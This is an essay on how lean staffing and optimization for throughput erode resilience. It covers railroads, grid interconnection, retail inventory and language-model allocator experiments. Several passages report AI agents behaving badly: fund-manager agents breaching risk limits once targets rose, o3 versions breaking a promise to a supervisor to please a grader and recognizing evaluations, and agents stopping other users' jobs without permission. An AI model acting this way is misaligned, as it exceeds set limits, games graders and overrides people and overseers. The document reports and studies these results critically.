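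Small cuts in staff can make recovery from a disruption much slower. Suppose a railroad has to run 95 trains a day, each with one crew, and illness keeps 10% of crews at home for ten days. With 100 crews, the railroad falls five trains behind each day and has a backlog of 50. Once everyone is back, it has five spare crews a day and clears the backlog in ten days. With 96 crews, the backlog reaches 86 trains, and the railroad has only one spare crew a day, so it takes 86 days to catch up.

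Cutting four crews therefore raises the peak backlog by about 70% but multiplies the total delay by eight. For a similar reason, Baghersad and Zobel recommend in *Organizational Resilience to Disruption Risks* that the initial loss, the largest loss and the total loss over time be measured separately. They studied manufacturers hit by disruptions between 2005 and 2014 and found that some kinds of slack improved only some of these measures.

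Something like the crew example happened in 2022, when demand had recovered from the pandemic but the railroads had trouble hiring and training crews. Shippers complained of missed deliveries and idle plants. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads' rates and service, held hearings in April. Its chairman, Martin Oberman, said the large railroads had cut 45,000 jobs, or 29% of their workforce, in six years. The board ordered BNSF, CSX, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific to submit recovery plans.

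BNSF's presence on that list suggests that thin staffing was more to blame than precision scheduling itself. The board also lacked good data on service. Its regular statistics covered measures such as train speed and time in yards, but included little on whether cars reached customers on the promised day.

The GAO found accident data from 2011 to 2021 inconclusive about the effect of precision scheduled railroading on safety, partly because railroads changed many things at once. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, to an overheated wheel bearing and didn't name precision scheduled railroading as the cause, though many people blamed it.

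The evidence about long trains is better. Peter Madsen and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the odds of derailing are 11% higher for a 100-car train than for a 50-car train, and 24% higher for a 200-car train, even after allowing for the smaller number of trains needed. The National Academies concluded the same year that long trains of mixed cars are harder to assemble and handle safely, and recommended that regulators require railroads to address the risk.

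In late 2022 the railroad Norfolk Southern said it would restore some slack by keeping more crews through downturns, so that it could serve customers when demand returned. In 2024 the activist investor Ancora campaigned to replace the company's leaders, citing its poor operating ratio among other failings, and won three seats on the board.

### When leanness is an error

Whether a buffer is worth its cost depends heavily on how long a replacement takes. Suppose an outage costs $1 million a day and a spare part costs $2 million a year to own. If a replacement takes ten days, the spare is worth owning only if the chance of needing it is above 20% a year. If a replacement takes 200 days, the break-even chance is 1%. Toyota's brake valve was close to the first case, while its chips were closer to the second, as are large transformers.

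Running lean is reasonable when someone has compared the savings with the possible losses and the people who save the money also bear most of the loss. A carmaker that runs out of a cheap, easily copied part loses some sales and mostly harms itself and its suppliers. An electricity utility that sells its last spare transformer improves its own accounts, but its customers lose power if a transformer in use fails.

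As with the old transformer, cutting the buffer is an error when the planner would do it whatever the risk. The order-size formula leaves out fires and the operating ratio leaves out sickness among crews, so a planner judged on either one would cut the buffer in both the ten-day and the 200-day case. Robust optimization wouldn't help until somebody added the risk of a missing part or crew to the model.

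## Evidence from experiments with AI allocators

Unlike a railroad that investors judge on its operating ratio, a language-model agent may have no set metric to optimize. People disagree about whether such an agent would favor whatever is easiest to measure by default. Researchers have run several experiments in which language models allocate scarce resources, but most tested fairness, rule-following or coordination, so they provide only indirect evidence about maintenance and resilience.

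### A mayor with twelve workers

The most direct claim that AI allocators favor one value over another concerns efficiency and equality. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models the role of a small-town mayor who assigns jobs to 12 workers. The workers were smaller language models of very different ability, and the jobs were research questions and math problems. A worker earned a commission for each job, whether or not the answer was right. The experiment used 63 sequences of 50 jobs, and each sequence took around 100 rounds because the mayor could reassign a job after a wrong answer.

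Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost of producing them. Equality was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if every worker gets the same number of jobs, and it is close to 0 if one worker gets them all. The combined score multiplies the two. The researchers also tested some simple rules:

| Mayor | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
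|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: pick the worker with the fewest jobs | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: pick from the most efficient workers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best combined score of any model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (most equal model) | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5-High (worst combined score) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

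Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian, meaning that they put total output ahead of equality. All 20 models did spread the jobs less evenly than random choice, but so would any mayor who took workers' skill into account. A mayor who cared only about output could have reached an efficiency of about 122, and no model got above 70. GPT-5-High's allocation was half as equal as random choice and only about a third more efficient, which looks more like poor judgment than a preference for output. Fifteen of the 20 models had a lower combined score than random choice.

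Each mayor started with the workers' results on standard tests. Many of the low-scoring models did poorly partly because they kept relying on these results after the workers had built up a record. For Grok 4, the number of jobs a worker received correlated at 0.88 with the initial test scores but only 0.26 with the worker's efficiency on the job. A utility's planner that did the same would give a transformer's official health score more weight than its recent faults, which would have been a mistake at North Hyde.

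The balance between equality and efficiency also shifted with the wording of the prompt. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, the equality of its allocations fell from 0.59 to 0.45. When the prompt included a threat of penalties for high inequality, equality rose by 0.08 on average across ten models and efficiency fell by 6.3. Because the balance shifts this easily, it probably doesn't reflect a deep preference.

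The benchmark can't settle the dispute, mainly because it put a number on both goals. The prompt asked the mayor to be fair and efficient, and the mayor saw both figures after every assignment. The results show how models trade one measured goal against another, but they don't show how models treat a goal that has no figure. No people played the mayor either, so the results can't show whether the models were worse than a human planner.

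*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people on a related question by giving the models the same puzzles about dividing goods that 150 people had answered. In one puzzle, the respondent plays one of four pirates sharing a treasure and has to say whether a $73 share is acceptable when the whole treasure is worth $236 to them (a quarter would be $59). The models applied stricter standards than people did. They were much more likely to accept divisions in which no pirate would prefer another's share, and their approval dropped sharply when a division met only a weaker standard. Unlike people, they almost never agreed to a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense.

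These models were judging their own share, and a model could be strict about that but careless when dividing things among others. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that language models favor totals and ignore fairness. The models' individual answers matched the human ones only 55% to 67% of the time, and the more advanced models did no better than the small ones.

### Losing a goal over a long run

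A planner has to keep several goals in mind for years. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this ability in two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each of four tasks.

In one task, the model could allocate up to 10 units per step between two goals, A and B. Each additional unit given to a goal earned a smaller reward, and the model was penalized for imbalance between the two goals. After each step, the model saw every reward and penalty separately.

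In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly sensibly at first, but from step 11 onward it put all 10 into A. A finished with a total of 1,076 and B with 154. An even split would have brought both to 615 and earned about a third more before penalties, by the task's logarithmic formula. Near the end, the model earned about 0.9 per step from A and lost more than 450 per step in penalties for the imbalance, and it could see both figures.

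This differs from the neglect in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where a planner cuts upkeep because its score doesn't include it. Here the scores included both goals, and neglecting one made them much worse. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, including that a model starts to copy its own recent actions. Some runs fit that explanation well. In one, GPT-4o mini was supposed to keep a quantity near 100 but kept increasing its consumption by 5 units at a time until the quantity reached about 11,000.

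The drift is worrying, but it is only weak evidence that AI planners would favor throughput, because the models kept different goals in different runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept A and dropped B, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite in a similar run. A planner with this fault might spend the whole budget on maintenance and never connect another customer. In a separate task of harvesting a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini took too little.

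The paper also describes examples instead of reporting how often the models failed, and some runs went well throughout. No one seems to have published a repeat on current models, which are much better at long tasks and may not drift in this way.

An earlier experiment found a more consistent bias toward the present. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents fish a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit, so the agents could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. The lake is a bit like a grid, in that taking too much now leaves less for later.

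The researchers tested 15 models on the lake and two similar resources. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for a full year in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. Piatti and colleagues attribute this largely to the models' failure to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Letting the agents talk to each other cut overuse by 21%. The models date from 2024, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

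More recent agents can fail in the other direction, leaving capacity unused instead of chasing output. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol completed six on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group also received a different number, and fell to 5.12 when they all received the same number. The different numbers seem to have helped the agents avoid all making the same choice, which suggests that poor coordination caused the lost output.

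### Targets against written limits

The evidence that AI planners favor measurable throughput over other values is stronger when someone sets them a target. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models business roles in which pursuing a goal could conflict with a rule. For example, a model acting as a fund manager had to pursue a return without putting too much money into one risky asset.

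When the user asked the fund manager to exceed the limit, all eight models refused every time, so they evidently recognized a request to break the rule. But when the user set a return target and said nothing about breaking rules, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of the decisions they carried out, and two others did so in more than 30%.

The researchers also ran the agents for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. A control group kept the original target throughout and never broke the limit. The table shows how often the other group broke it:

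| Model managing the fund | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| Average of all eight models | 0% | 87.5% | 84% |

GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had looked very safe in one-off decisions, with violations in only 0.3% of the fund-management cases, so a short trial would have missed the problem. The problem also appeared suddenly when the target rose, so a regulator watching for a gradual increase would have had no warning.

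The models behaved better in a hiring role, where the final target implied a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight paid less than the minimum at least sometimes, but GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

The higher targets were impossible to meet legally, so an agent had to miss the target or break the rule. The violation rates leave out decisions in which an agent took no action, so declining to trade does not lower them. People also break rules to meet sales targets, so the lack of a human comparison matters here.

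These results still matter for utilities. A solver can't go below a hard minimum, such as two repair crews on call, but a language-model agent given the same minimum in a written request may treat it as one consideration among several. A connection target that rises each year could then lead the agent to go below the minimum. The experiment shows that agents can break a limit to meet a target. However, the limits on investments and wages were also numbers, so it doesn't test whether agents favor the target because it is easier to count.

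### What training rewards

Targets may have such an effect partly because of how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and the scores determine the reward. A model could learn to do the task well or to work out what the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping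 a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. This is how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version was about five times as sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes. Later versions also sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied.

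If this carries over to planning, a heavily trained agent might search a utility's files for signs of how someone will score its plan. Most of those signs would be figures such as a connection target or last year's output, so the agent might favor megawatts even if the request never mentioned them. This is a guess, since Højmark and colleagues studied coding, not budgets, and companies normally add safety training before releasing a model.

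The effect can also work in either direction. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, more often than the early version did under either belief. An agent that expected experienced engineers to judge its plan on upkeep might protect upkeep very well. But automated graders can reward only what they can check, and checking whether a program runs today is much easier than checking whether someone can maintain it in ten years.

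### Priorities given in words

A language-model agent can respond to a need that is not expressed as a number. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) set up a computing budget too small for all the jobs a group of 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run overnight. The researchers conveyed how important their jobs were only by describing deadlines and consequences. The experimenters gave each job a value for scoring.

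When a single agent acted for the whole group, the arrangement most like an AI planner, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value and Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 32%. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could send messages, the figures fell to 30% and 12%. So Opus 5 made considerable use of priorities expressed in words, but even as a single agent it missed 36% of the possible value. The experiment compared one agent with many, so it doesn't show whether the single agent would have done better if the priorities had been given as numbers.

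Some of the separate agents raised the score at the expense of consent, which the score didn't measure. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

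Paliskara and colleagues also tested agents in a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment and then rebook the displaced patient. The clinic would see the same number of patients that day either way, so an agent trying only to maximize the number of appointments would have no reason to make the change.

With a separate agent for each caller, Opus 5 succeeded for 70.5% of urgent patients and Sonnet 5 for 65.3%. When Opus 5 agents failed, they had often booked the patient for a later day to avoid disturbing the schedule. Sonnet 5 agents often suggested a waiting list or the emergency department instead. The researchers told the agents not to pass urgent patients to an alternative, to act on information from any caller and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, so much of the apparent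 neglect came from missing instructions. Both rates were higher than when a single agent handled every patient.

Instructions also worked in a simulated electricity market. In *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity*, Jadhav and More (2026) had a language model set price limits, subsidies and carbon allowances every six hours for households in Budapest. The prompt told it to reduce inequality in the share of income households spend on energy, without raising the overall cost.

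| Policy | Inequality (Gini) | Average share of income spent on energy | Daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.351 | 24.7% | €148 |
| Fixed rule | 0.330 | 21.7% | €136 |
| Language model | 0.305 | 17.7% | €120 |

No one in the simulation pays for the subsidy, so lower bills are poor evidence that the system as a whole became cheaper. The size of the subsidy explained 98.5% of the differences in inequality between policies. The experiment mainly shows that a model told to favor poorer households chose a suitable subsidy. It used only five simulated populations, so the model's advantage over the fixed rule on inequality could be due to chance.

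In the simulation, the language model set the economic terms, but a separate program checked all trades against the physical limits of the network and scaled them back when necessary. There were no violations of voltage or line limits with this check, and 55 without it. A utility could enforce a minimum number of crews or spare parts in the same way, so the minimum would hold even when the agent was under pressure to meet a target.

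### Repairs that work and repairs that last

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of upkeep, though it involves computer systems. It tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 12 tasks, such as recovering a crashed server or setting up a storage system. The agents saw a description of each task but not the checks that would follow. Some checks tested whether the system worked, some tested whether the fix lasted, for example by restarting the system, and others tested whether the agent had cleaned up after itself.

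The agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on durability and only 38.9% on cleanup. All 18 combinations left some cleanup undone. This is roughly what one would expect from a planner that favors visible output, since users notice at once when a service comes back but may not notice a leftover temporary setting for months.

Some of the drop may instead reflect harder tasks, because the three kinds of check came from different mixes of tasks. The averages also don't separate agents that knew about a duty and skipped it from agents that never realized they had it. Cleanup didn't compete for a fixed budget, although the agents typically had only 30 minutes per task. Human administrators leave things behind too, but none took the test, so there is no human rate for comparison.

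### An experiment on upkeep

No published experiment seems to have compared how AI planners treat the same need for upkeep or resilience when it is given as a number, described in words, or left out. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. The planner would get the $6 million budget and choose between connecting the factory and replacing the old transformer. Replacement is the better buy if the transformer's annual chance of failure is above 3%. That chance would be 10% in half the trials and 1% in the other half.

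In the number version, the request would give the transformer's chance of failing and the $80 million cost of a failure. In the words version, an inspector's note would describe the transformer's condition and the customers who depend on it. In the silent version, the request would list replacing the transformer as an option without comment, and the inspector's report would be in a folder the planner could open.

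The written notes have to carry as much information as the numbers, since it is reasonable to give less weight to a vague warning. A separate group of engineers could read each note and estimate the chance of failure and its cost. The researchers would then use only the notes for which most engineers gave similar estimates.

The experiment should also include a version that describes the connection in words and the transformer's risk as a number, to show whether a planner favors numbers, as people do, or throughput however it is described. These invented figures show how often a planner might replace the transformers with a 10% chance of failure:

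| What the planner sees | No lean | Lean toward numbers | Lean toward throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as numbers | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Risk in words, connection as a number | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Risk as a number, connection in words | 95% | 98% | 60% |
| Risk only in the folder | 90% | 40% | 40% |

A planner that always chose the transformer would score perfectly on these cases, so cases with sound transformers matter just as much. Too much protection can be very expensive. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) calculates costs for a supply chain that can add stock when a storm threatens. A small extra buffer at the importer saved about 6 cost units per run on average, while a buffer eight times as large added about 111.

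The best single measure is how much more often the planner replaces a transformer when the chance of failure rises from 1% to 10%, because it doesn't require agreement about the $80 million. If a planner responds strongly to the chance of failure but barely to the inspector's note, it is neglecting what nobody has quantified.

Some runs should last 30 budget years, with a connection target that rises every ten years in one group and stays fixed in a control group, because the fund managers broke their limit only after their target rose. The files should also look like a real utility's, so that the planner is less likely to recognize the evaluation. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized an evaluation and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. A planner that did this could look more careful than it is.

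Experienced engineers should take the same test. If their decisions are roughly independent, about 25 per version would usually be enough to detect a fall in correct replacements from 95% to 60%. Detecting a fall to only 85% would take about 140 per version, or ten from each of 14 engineers. Running the AI planners would cost far less, so the researchers could test many models and several wordings of the request.

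## Evidence from AI planning tools now in use

Utilities, retailers and government offices already use AI to help decide what to connect, stock or cancel. Critics expect these systems to optimize for speed and savings without protecting reliability and upkeep. Defenders reply that reliability is usually a constraint and that faster calculation makes it easier to check. Few operators publish an objective function, so most of the evidence comes indirectly from what each system does, which decisions people still make and which results the operator chooses to report.

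### AI in grid-connection studies

Before a power plant or large customer joins the grid, the operator studies whether the connection would overload lines or disturb voltages, and which upgrades it would require. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC, starts this process with the help of HyperQ, an AI tool from Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company. HyperQ checks applications for such things as proof that the developer owns the land. It can check applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article Google paid for. PJM (2026) says the tool picks out sections of documents for further review.

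PJM's rules put the projects that are most ready first, and HyperQ doesn't choose which projects join the grid. Developers have to pay deposits and show that they control their site before a study begins. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that 715 of 811 applications passed the initial screening in August 2026. Rules like these favor projects that can start soon over those the grid needs most, but people wrote them and can make exceptions. In 2025, PJM moved 51 projects forward largely because they would make the grid more reliable.

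When the partnership began in 2025, PJM's Aftab Khan told POWER Magazine that it was "very difficult at this time to quantify" the gains. PJM now expects HyperQ to shorten studies and is evaluating it during the current cycle, which should produce signed agreements in 2028. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives a baseline from the two previous groups of projects. The table shows the average time PJM took to study their effects on the grid:

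| Study phase | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 days (306 projects) | 117 days (450 projects) |
| 2 | 183 days (216 projects) | 185 days (270 projects) |
| 3 | 152 days (130 projects) | Not yet reported |

The two groups took almost the same time, so a large drop in the current cycle would be noticeable, but it would be hard to attribute to HyperQ because PJM tightened its entry requirements at the same time. HyperQ also works mainly on applications, which PJM screens before these studies start, so much of its effect may not appear in the figures. PJM could learn more about HyperQ's effect by having staff review a random sample of applications without it.

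PJM also plans to cut the whole process from two years to one. PJM (2026) attributes the reduction to studying power plants and large customers together and removing speculative projects earlier, and does not mention AI.

Duke Energy, a large utility based in North Carolina, uses AI agents to run simulations in parallel and check the results against regulatory standards, according to Latitude Media's *Load growth is forcing lagging utilities to the cloud*. The article's claim that this cut the process from months to hours comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which built the tool with Duke and is presenting it to other utilities as a model to copy.

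Duke's planning tools seem to treat reliability as a constraint. Amazon's *Duke Energy Collaborates with AWS to Develop Smart Grid Solutions* (2022) describes tools that estimate how much load the grid can take without harming reliability, then recommend the most cost-effective fix. As with the 3% rule for transformers, this approach provides no incentive to exceed the required level.

In AWS's demonstration *Generator interconnection automation using multi-agent collaboration*, which uses mock data, one language-model agent checks applications, another launches the engineering studies and a third drafts the contract. A human reviewer approves or rejects each application before the studies begin. The studies follow a fixed sequence that includes short-circuit and stability analysis, so an agent can't skip those steps.

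However, AWS suggests that an agent could also write the sequence from a user's request, for example when a developer withdraws and the remaining projects need a new study. The safeguard would then depend on the agent including every necessary step. AWS also tells its supervising agent to ask people for input only after it has tried everything else. That saves time, but an engineer might want to hear about a doubtful figure sooner.

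Two other projects are mostly at the research stage and don't yet provide evidence about how AI-assisted planning affects reliability on a real grid. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds AI tools for running the grid, speeding up connection studies and supporting operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

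### Speed, megawatts and what happens after connection

Automation software at MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, took 10 days to reproduce a study that had taken people nearly two years. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, said the results were "largely similar", according to pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). This comparison is better evidence than a vendor's estimate because both methods studied the same projects. But the differences between the results matter more than their overall similarity. If the software found 98 of the 100 overloads in the manual study, the results would be largely similar, but the two it missed could still cause a blackout. The software might also have found problems the engineers missed.

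Faster tools have not clearly sped up the queue as a whole. The trade group Advanced Energy United found significant progress on reform by June 2026 but no evidence yet that grid operators were processing requests more quickly (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*).

Study time is also a poor proxy for electricity delivered. PJM connected about 2.1 GW of new capacity in 2025, while projects totaling about 46 GW had signed agreements, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. At that rate, connecting them all would take about 22 years. PJM says that permits and supply-chain delays are holding up many projects that have already cleared its studies. A tool that halved study times could look successful while adding very little power to the grid.

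PJM's published metrics cover days, projects and withdrawals, but not how the grid performs after a project connects. FERC's Order No. 2023 adds to the emphasis on speed by setting fixed study deadlines, with penalties that start at $1,000 per business day. Penalties for breaking a mandatory reliability standard can be far higher, at over $1 million a day, but a bad study may go unnoticed for years, unlike a missed deadline.

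The only direct claim about outages comes from a seller, the head of AWS's energy business. In *Utilities can use AI to solve grid backlogs*, Santamaria (2026) writes that the first utilities to adopt AI-powered grid planning are getting faster approvals, fewer outages and lower costs. Outages also depend heavily on weather, trees and old equipment, so testing the claim requires a comparison with similar utilities that didn't use the tools.

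Counting failures after connection would take a long time. Suppose 2% of projects studied by hand later cause a serious problem, and 4% of those studied with AI do. Researchers would need about 1,140 completed projects of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. PJM's current cycle has only 715 projects, and many of those will probably never be built. It would be quicker to have independent engineers repeat a random sample of studies without seeing the first results, then count the problems each method missed.

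### Whether faster studies help reliability

Tapestry's general manager, Page Crahan, argues that checking application documents is not the best use of a power engineer's time, which is hard to dispute because the checks include whether a letter has the right letterhead. But Crahan does not say how engineers use the time saved. If a team of 20 engineers saved a fifth of its hours, it would gain the equivalent of four full-time engineers, who could re-examine old equipment settings or process more applications. A manager facing a long queue and a daily penalty for delay would probably have them process more applications.

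Faster analysis can improve reliability more directly by letting engineers test more failures. The N-1 rule covers only single failures, but one storm can cause several. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to check, but 499,500 pairs. At one second per case, the single failures take about 17 minutes and the pairs take almost six days. A method 500 times as fast would check all the pairs in about 17 minutes.

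*Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (2026) is part of a line of research on using machine learning to speed up contingency analysis. The usual fast approximations cannot accurately represent voltage, so they can miss voltage problems. Machine-learning models can include voltage, but they are least trustworthy in situations unlike their training data, which may be the dangerous ones. Engineers should therefore use them to find suspicious cases and then run the full calculation on those.

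ERCOT seems to want AI partly to improve reliability. An ERCOT roadmap (2025) lists machine-learning models for optimal power flow under the heading of reliability. Optimal power flow is the problem of deciding how much each power plant should produce, and its standard form minimizes cost, with safe limits as constraints. Solving it faster could give operators more time to respond to trouble, or let them run the system closer to its limits.

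### New York's audit of utilities

New York's Public Service Commission has opened an inquiry into how utilities use AI. On September 17, 2026, it gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use and disclose their policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission's concerns include invented answers, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The inquiry is not a finding that AI has harmed reliability.

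Many of the known uses are for maintenance. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone data on vegetation near its lines. DISTRIBUTECH's *How Duke Energy used generative AI for DER growth and grid reliability* describes how Duke and AWS applied AI to the health of transformers. These tools are evidence against the idea that utilities want AI only for throughput. But utilities must also act on the faults they find. National Grid kept a transformer at North Hyde in service despite an alarming reading from it.

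The commission's list also includes National Grid's US business, which uses a system from the startup GridCARE to free up capacity for large customers. Such systems find room for non-firm connections, in which the customer uses less power at peak times. Utility Dive reports that the partnership could shorten the time large customers in New York wait for power. In Oregon, Portland General Electric said in 2025 that similar work with GridCARE would free more than 80 MW for data centers in 2026.

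Connecting customers that cut their demand at peak hours can be a good use of spare capacity, though it may take away time that maintenance crews need. Suppose a substation can carry 100 MW, or 70 MW while one transformer is out for maintenance. Existing customers use 90 MW for 50 hours a year and at most 60 MW the rest of the time, so crews can work in almost any month. A new 40 MW data center that drops to 10 MW in the 50 peak hours fits within the 100 MW limit. But the substation now carries up to 100 MW for the rest of the year too, so crews can never take the transformer out. The utility can fix this by requiring the data center to cut back during maintenance as well, but scoring a planner on megawatts freed doesn't reward it for adding that requirement. The North Hyde substation missed its maintenance in 2024 because the grid needed the equipment in service.

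An inventory of AI uses won't reveal such problems unless it lists what each system optimizes. The commission's definition of an AI system refers to "human-defined objectives", so the commission could reasonably ask the utilities to state them.

### Stock control at Amazon and Alibaba

Retailers have given AI more authority than utilities have, and they have run better experiments. In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Dhruv Madeka and colleagues at Amazon trained a reinforcement-learning system to decide how much of each product to buy. They built a simulator from past data to work out what different orders would have earned. The reward was sales revenue minus the cost of stock, with later revenue and costs discounted.

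Amazon then ran a randomized trial on about 10,000 products for 26 weeks. The new system held roughly 12% less inventory than the existing one, with no statistically significant loss of revenue. This is good evidence that some of the old stock was unnecessary in normal conditions. The trial is much weaker evidence about resilience, because a half-year trial has about a 2.5% chance of including a shock that comes once in 20 years.

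Whether the reduction was wise depends on how much harm running out does. In the simplest stocking problem, a retailer should stock enough to meet demand with probability u/(u + o), where u is the cost of being one unit short and o is the cost of one unit left over. Suppose weekly demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and each leftover unit costs $1. If each lost sale costs the retailer $3 in profit, it should meet demand 75% of the time, which takes about 113 units. If the product is a medicine and each missing unit does $99 of harm, it should stock about 147. An AI planner that counts only the $3 of lost profit would stock 113 in both cases.

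Amazon's researchers have also studied limited storage space. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) adds a second neural network that predicts a shadow price for the space, so the buying system orders less when space is scarce. The historical data contained only one sequence of storage limits, so the researchers generated many other plausible ones for testing. That is a sensible way to prepare a planner for conditions it hasn't seen, but the results came from simulations based on past data, without a field trial.

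The best evidence from a real shock comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (2023), by Jiaxi Liu and colleagues, describes a switch from a system in which buyers could ignore the algorithm's recommendations to one in which its orders were final. The algorithm kept less stock than the human buyers and had fewer shortages.

During China's Covid lockdowns, Alibaba's human buyers panicked and ordered too much, which made swings in demand larger for suppliers further up the chain. The AI system overordered less, because it had learned to recognize changes in how quickly and completely suppliers delivered. Kornai's factory managers hoarded for the same reason as the buyers. Alibaba employees took part in the study, and the lockdowns were not a controlled experiment. Still, the AI system probably handled this shock better than experienced people did.

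A later paper, *DeepStock* (Xie and colleagues, 2025), reports that Alibaba had deployed reinforcement learning across its whole Tmall platform. The paper notes that standard versions had given mixed results and were very sensitive to their settings. Even with enormous amounts of data, Alibaba found it useful to build in older inventory rules, such as topping up stock to a target level.

### City layouts

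AI city planners are still research projects, but their objectives are unusually clear. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a system to place land uses and roads in a neighborhood. Its reward combined how easily residents could reach services, how well green space covered the area, and the quality of the road network. The system's layouts scored higher than those of professional planners on these measures.

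That result is weak evidence of which plans were better overall, because the system, unlike the planners, had trained on the scoring formula. The formula also omitted flood drainage, the cost of upkeep and residents' attachment to existing places. Extra roads could raise the traffic score and leave the city with more to repair.

The researchers recommended that people sketch the concept, let the system fill in the layout and then adjust it. They also asked 100 planners to compare plans without knowing who had made them, and plans from this joint method tended to do well. Their judgments are more informative than the formula because planners can notice things it leaves out. But the planners were judging drawings, which don't show how a neighborhood will look after 20 years of deferred maintenance.

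Later work scored plans on more values. In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (2024), Zhou and colleagues used language models to play a planner and thousands of residents in two areas of Beijing. The planner revised its layout after the residents discussed it. The plans did better than those of human experts on services and green space, and better than earlier methods on satisfaction and inclusion. The study still did not score maintenance. Its satisfaction scores came from simulated residents, though a city could use this method to find likely objections early.

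### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The clearest case of AI marking maintenance for cuts comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office, wrote a program that used a language model to find VA contracts to cancel, which it labeled "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and results, which Brandon Roberts, Vernal Coleman and Eric Umansky described in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025).

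The instructions told the model to keep contracts for direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, and to mark any that were several layers removed from it. The model also had to mark work that VA employees could easily do themselves, though it had no information about who those employees were or how busy they were. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words.

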